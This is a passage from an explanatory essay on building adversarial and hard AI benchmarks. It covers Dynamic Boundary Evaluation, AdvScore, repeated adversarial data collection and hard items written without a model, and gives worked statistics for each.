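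*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* proposed Dynamic Boundary Evaluation in May 2026. The method looks for items that a model passes about half the time instead of items that it fails. In the one-parameter formula, an item that a model passes with probability p carries information p(1 − p) about the model's ability. This is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%, so one item passed 50% of the time gives about as much information as 25 items passed 99% of the time.

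The method covers four areas: refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following detailed instructions, and sticking to a correct answer when a user objects. In each area it works as follows:

1. Nine reference models answer each candidate item 40 times. An item enters the bank if at least one of them passes it between 20% and 80% of the time.
2. The one-parameter formula places all the items and models on one scale, and the item difficulties then stay fixed.
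3. A new model answers items from the bank one after another. After each answer, a program updates the estimate of the model's ability and picks the most informative item remaining.
4. If the model falls outside the panel's range, a search program composes new items and favours those with a high value of 1 − 2|p − 0.5|. This is 1 when the model passes half the time and 0 when it always passes or always fails. The nine reference models then answer the new items, which puts them on the same scale.

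The search generally gave harder items to more capable models, with rank correlations from 0.90 to 0.97 across the four areas. The next test used five models from families outside the panel. In 7 of the 20 combinations of model and area, the new model lay beyond the panel's range, where the quick estimate from step 3 was often poor. For Falcon-H1R-7B on harmful requests, the quick estimate differed by 1.3 units from the estimate based on the whole bank. Adding 47 new items reduced this gap to less than 0.2, but the gap for phi-4 in the same area hardly changed.

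Dynamic Boundary Evaluation reduces the bunching of scores near zero or 100%, and it doesn't define difficulty by one model's failures. But its search can still select items that are unusually hard for the model it is targeting. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on harmful requests, the search looked for items the model would pass about half the time, but the formula later predicted that it should pass 83% of them on average. Some of these items were probably hard for that model in particular, and relying on them would underestimate its ability. This result was not typical, since the average prediction was between 40% and 60% in 29 of the 36 combinations of reference model and area.

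The method also requires many answers. The panel gave about 430,000 for the 1,191 items in the four banks, not counting those for rejected candidates. Since models answer different items, comparing them depends on the formula's assumption that items have the same order of difficulty for every model.

### Requiring people to do better

None of these methods asks whether people can answer the items. AdvScore does, by counting an item as adversarial only if it is harder for models than for people. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, fit the two-parameter formula to answers from both groups:

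P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty))).

They average the abilities of the people who are better than the average person, and do the same for models. The margin μ is the difference between those two groups' chances of answering the item correctly. The score is then

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ),

where δ measures how much the chance of success varies among the ablest people, and κ rewards items that separate strong test-takers from weak ones. With the definition in the paper, κ simplifies to 1 − exp(−slope). For an item with a slope of 1, on which skilled people succeed 90% of the time and skilled models 70%, with δ at 0.05, the score is 0.2/1.05 × 1.63, or 0.31. A dataset's score is the average over its items.

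AdvScore deals well with wrong answer keys. When the key is wrong, able people and able models are both marked wrong, so the margin is close to zero. It also helps with ambiguous questions, such as the paper's example asking for the capital of Georgia, where the answer could be Atlanta or Tbilisi. Ability hardly affects who gives the expected answer to such questions, so the fitted slope is nearly flat and the margin is again close to zero. The discount δ contributes little here, because everyone has about the same chance of giving that answer. The discount may also penalise a sound, difficult question that the very best people answer much more reliably than other experts.

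Sung and colleagues compared four datasets using ten models:

| Dataset | Margin μ | κ | δ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA (their own trivia questions) | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe (trivia written to fool models) | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| FM2 (claims to check as true or false) | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle (two-step general knowledge) | −0.12 | 0.93 | 0.11 | −0.21 |

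TrickMe scored highest when the calculation used only models from 2020, but its score fell sharply as newer models were added. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022.

The ranking depends partly on which people took part. AdvQA's respondents included eight teams of trivia experts, while Bamboogle's were crowdworkers, one of whom answered "No idea" when asked who directed the highest-grossing film. With experts, Bamboogle's margin might have been positive. Finding suitable people is also the main practical difficulty, as Sung and colleagues acknowledge, and a benchmark like Humanity's Last Exam would need several specialists for each question. A more basic limit is that once models outperform the available people in a subject, no item there can score above zero, however much the models differ from one another.

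### Competitions and repeated rounds

Bowman and Dahl propose supplementing an ordinary benchmark with periodic competitions, which would measure how hard it is to find valid items that each system gets wrong. No system would be specially penalised, because people would search for such items against all of them.

The AdversarialQA project shows roughly how a competition to write questions that models fail could work. Its writers beat the weakest model most often and the strongest least often. This ranking is sensible and doesn't need a shared set of failed items. A competition would also weaken the incentive to build a model that makes different mistakes instead of fewer, which worries Bowman and Dahl. A developer could try to do this by avoiding the reference model's training data, but competitors would look for the new mistakes. To be fair, a competition would have to give every system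 equally skilled writers, check questions well enough to reject bad ones, and repeat the work whenever an important model appeared. The results still wouldn't show how often a model fails on ordinary questions.

One alternative is to keep collecting failures and adding them to one growing dataset. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) analysed a version of this process where developers also train on the data. In each round, people find the current model's errors, mix them with the earlier data and train a new model on the mixture. The theory assumes that each new model has an error rate of at most ε on its mixture, and that people can find every kind of error.

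The first few rounds help a great deal. Suppose ε is 1%. The first model is wrong on at most 1% of the original data. The second trains on an equal mix of the original data and the first model's errors, so it can be wrong on at most 2% of those errors. Both models are therefore wrong on at most 0.02% of the original data. After a third round, by the same reasoning, a majority vote among the three models has an error of at most 11ε², or 0.11%.

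More rounds may not help, because each batch becomes a smaller part of the mixture. With ten equal batches, a model that is wrong on 1% of the mixture could be wrong on 10% of any one batch, including cases that earlier models had learned to handle. Shirali and colleagues prove that the vote's error can stay at ε²/8 or more, however many rounds are run. Running the three-round process three times, with each result fed into the next, reduces the error to the order of ε³ but requires nine rounds of training.

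This is a worst-case result, so they also ran 100 simulations on CIFAR-10 and 50 on SNLI. They used only items that one model had already classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible. On average, the error still levelled off above zero. Real data collection has run for as many as 20 rounds, in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), which stopped because performance on the validation sets was beginning to level off. This agrees with the theory but only weakly supports it, since most learning curves flatten eventually.

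The limit on progress matters less for benchmarks that nobody is supposed to train on. The theory's result about random labels applies to them more directly. If more than a fraction ε of the items have random labels, those items soon make up a substantial part of the mixture, because no model can reliably get them right. The labels therefore need to be checked again in each round of selection.

### Hard items written without any model

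A sceptic could say that all these corrections are needed only because builders select items that models fail. Bowman and Dahl argue for making ordinary benchmarks harder, larger and more accurate instead. If nobody looks at a model's answers while choosing items, no model is penalised for having been used as the filter, there are no chance failures to correct for, and the easy items stay in.

One good source of such items is OpenTWBench's set of national examination questions, which has 253,674 usable items. Where a question appeared more than once over the years, the official answers agreed 99.91% of the time. With that many items, even the difference between 98% and 98.1% would be about two and a half standard errors. New mathematics competitions are another good source. *MathArena* (2025) used their problems as soon as they appeared, which kept them out of the training data of existing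 models. Its first results covered 149 problems from five competitions.

But writing many new items is expensive. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 simple language items, each labelled by ten people, would cost over a million dollars even on optimistic assumptions about speed. Also, items that are hard for people may be easy for models. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, Claude Opus 4.6 had a nearly perfect score on the 2026 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. MathArena itself has started selecting problems, for Apex and for a companion set of 48 problems on which the leading models of the time scored about 50%.

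Ordinary hard items are the better choice when enough of them exist at the right difficulty. When they don't, small filtered sets like Apex are a poor substitute for a large test, since a score of 50% on 12 problems has a standard error of 14 points. *A.X K2 Technical Report* averages scores over eight answers to each problem, which reduces the effect of chance in a model's answers but doesn't add problems. A builder who has to select on failure can at least keep a random sample of the items the reference model passed. In the invented pool, that means adding 72 items to the 280.
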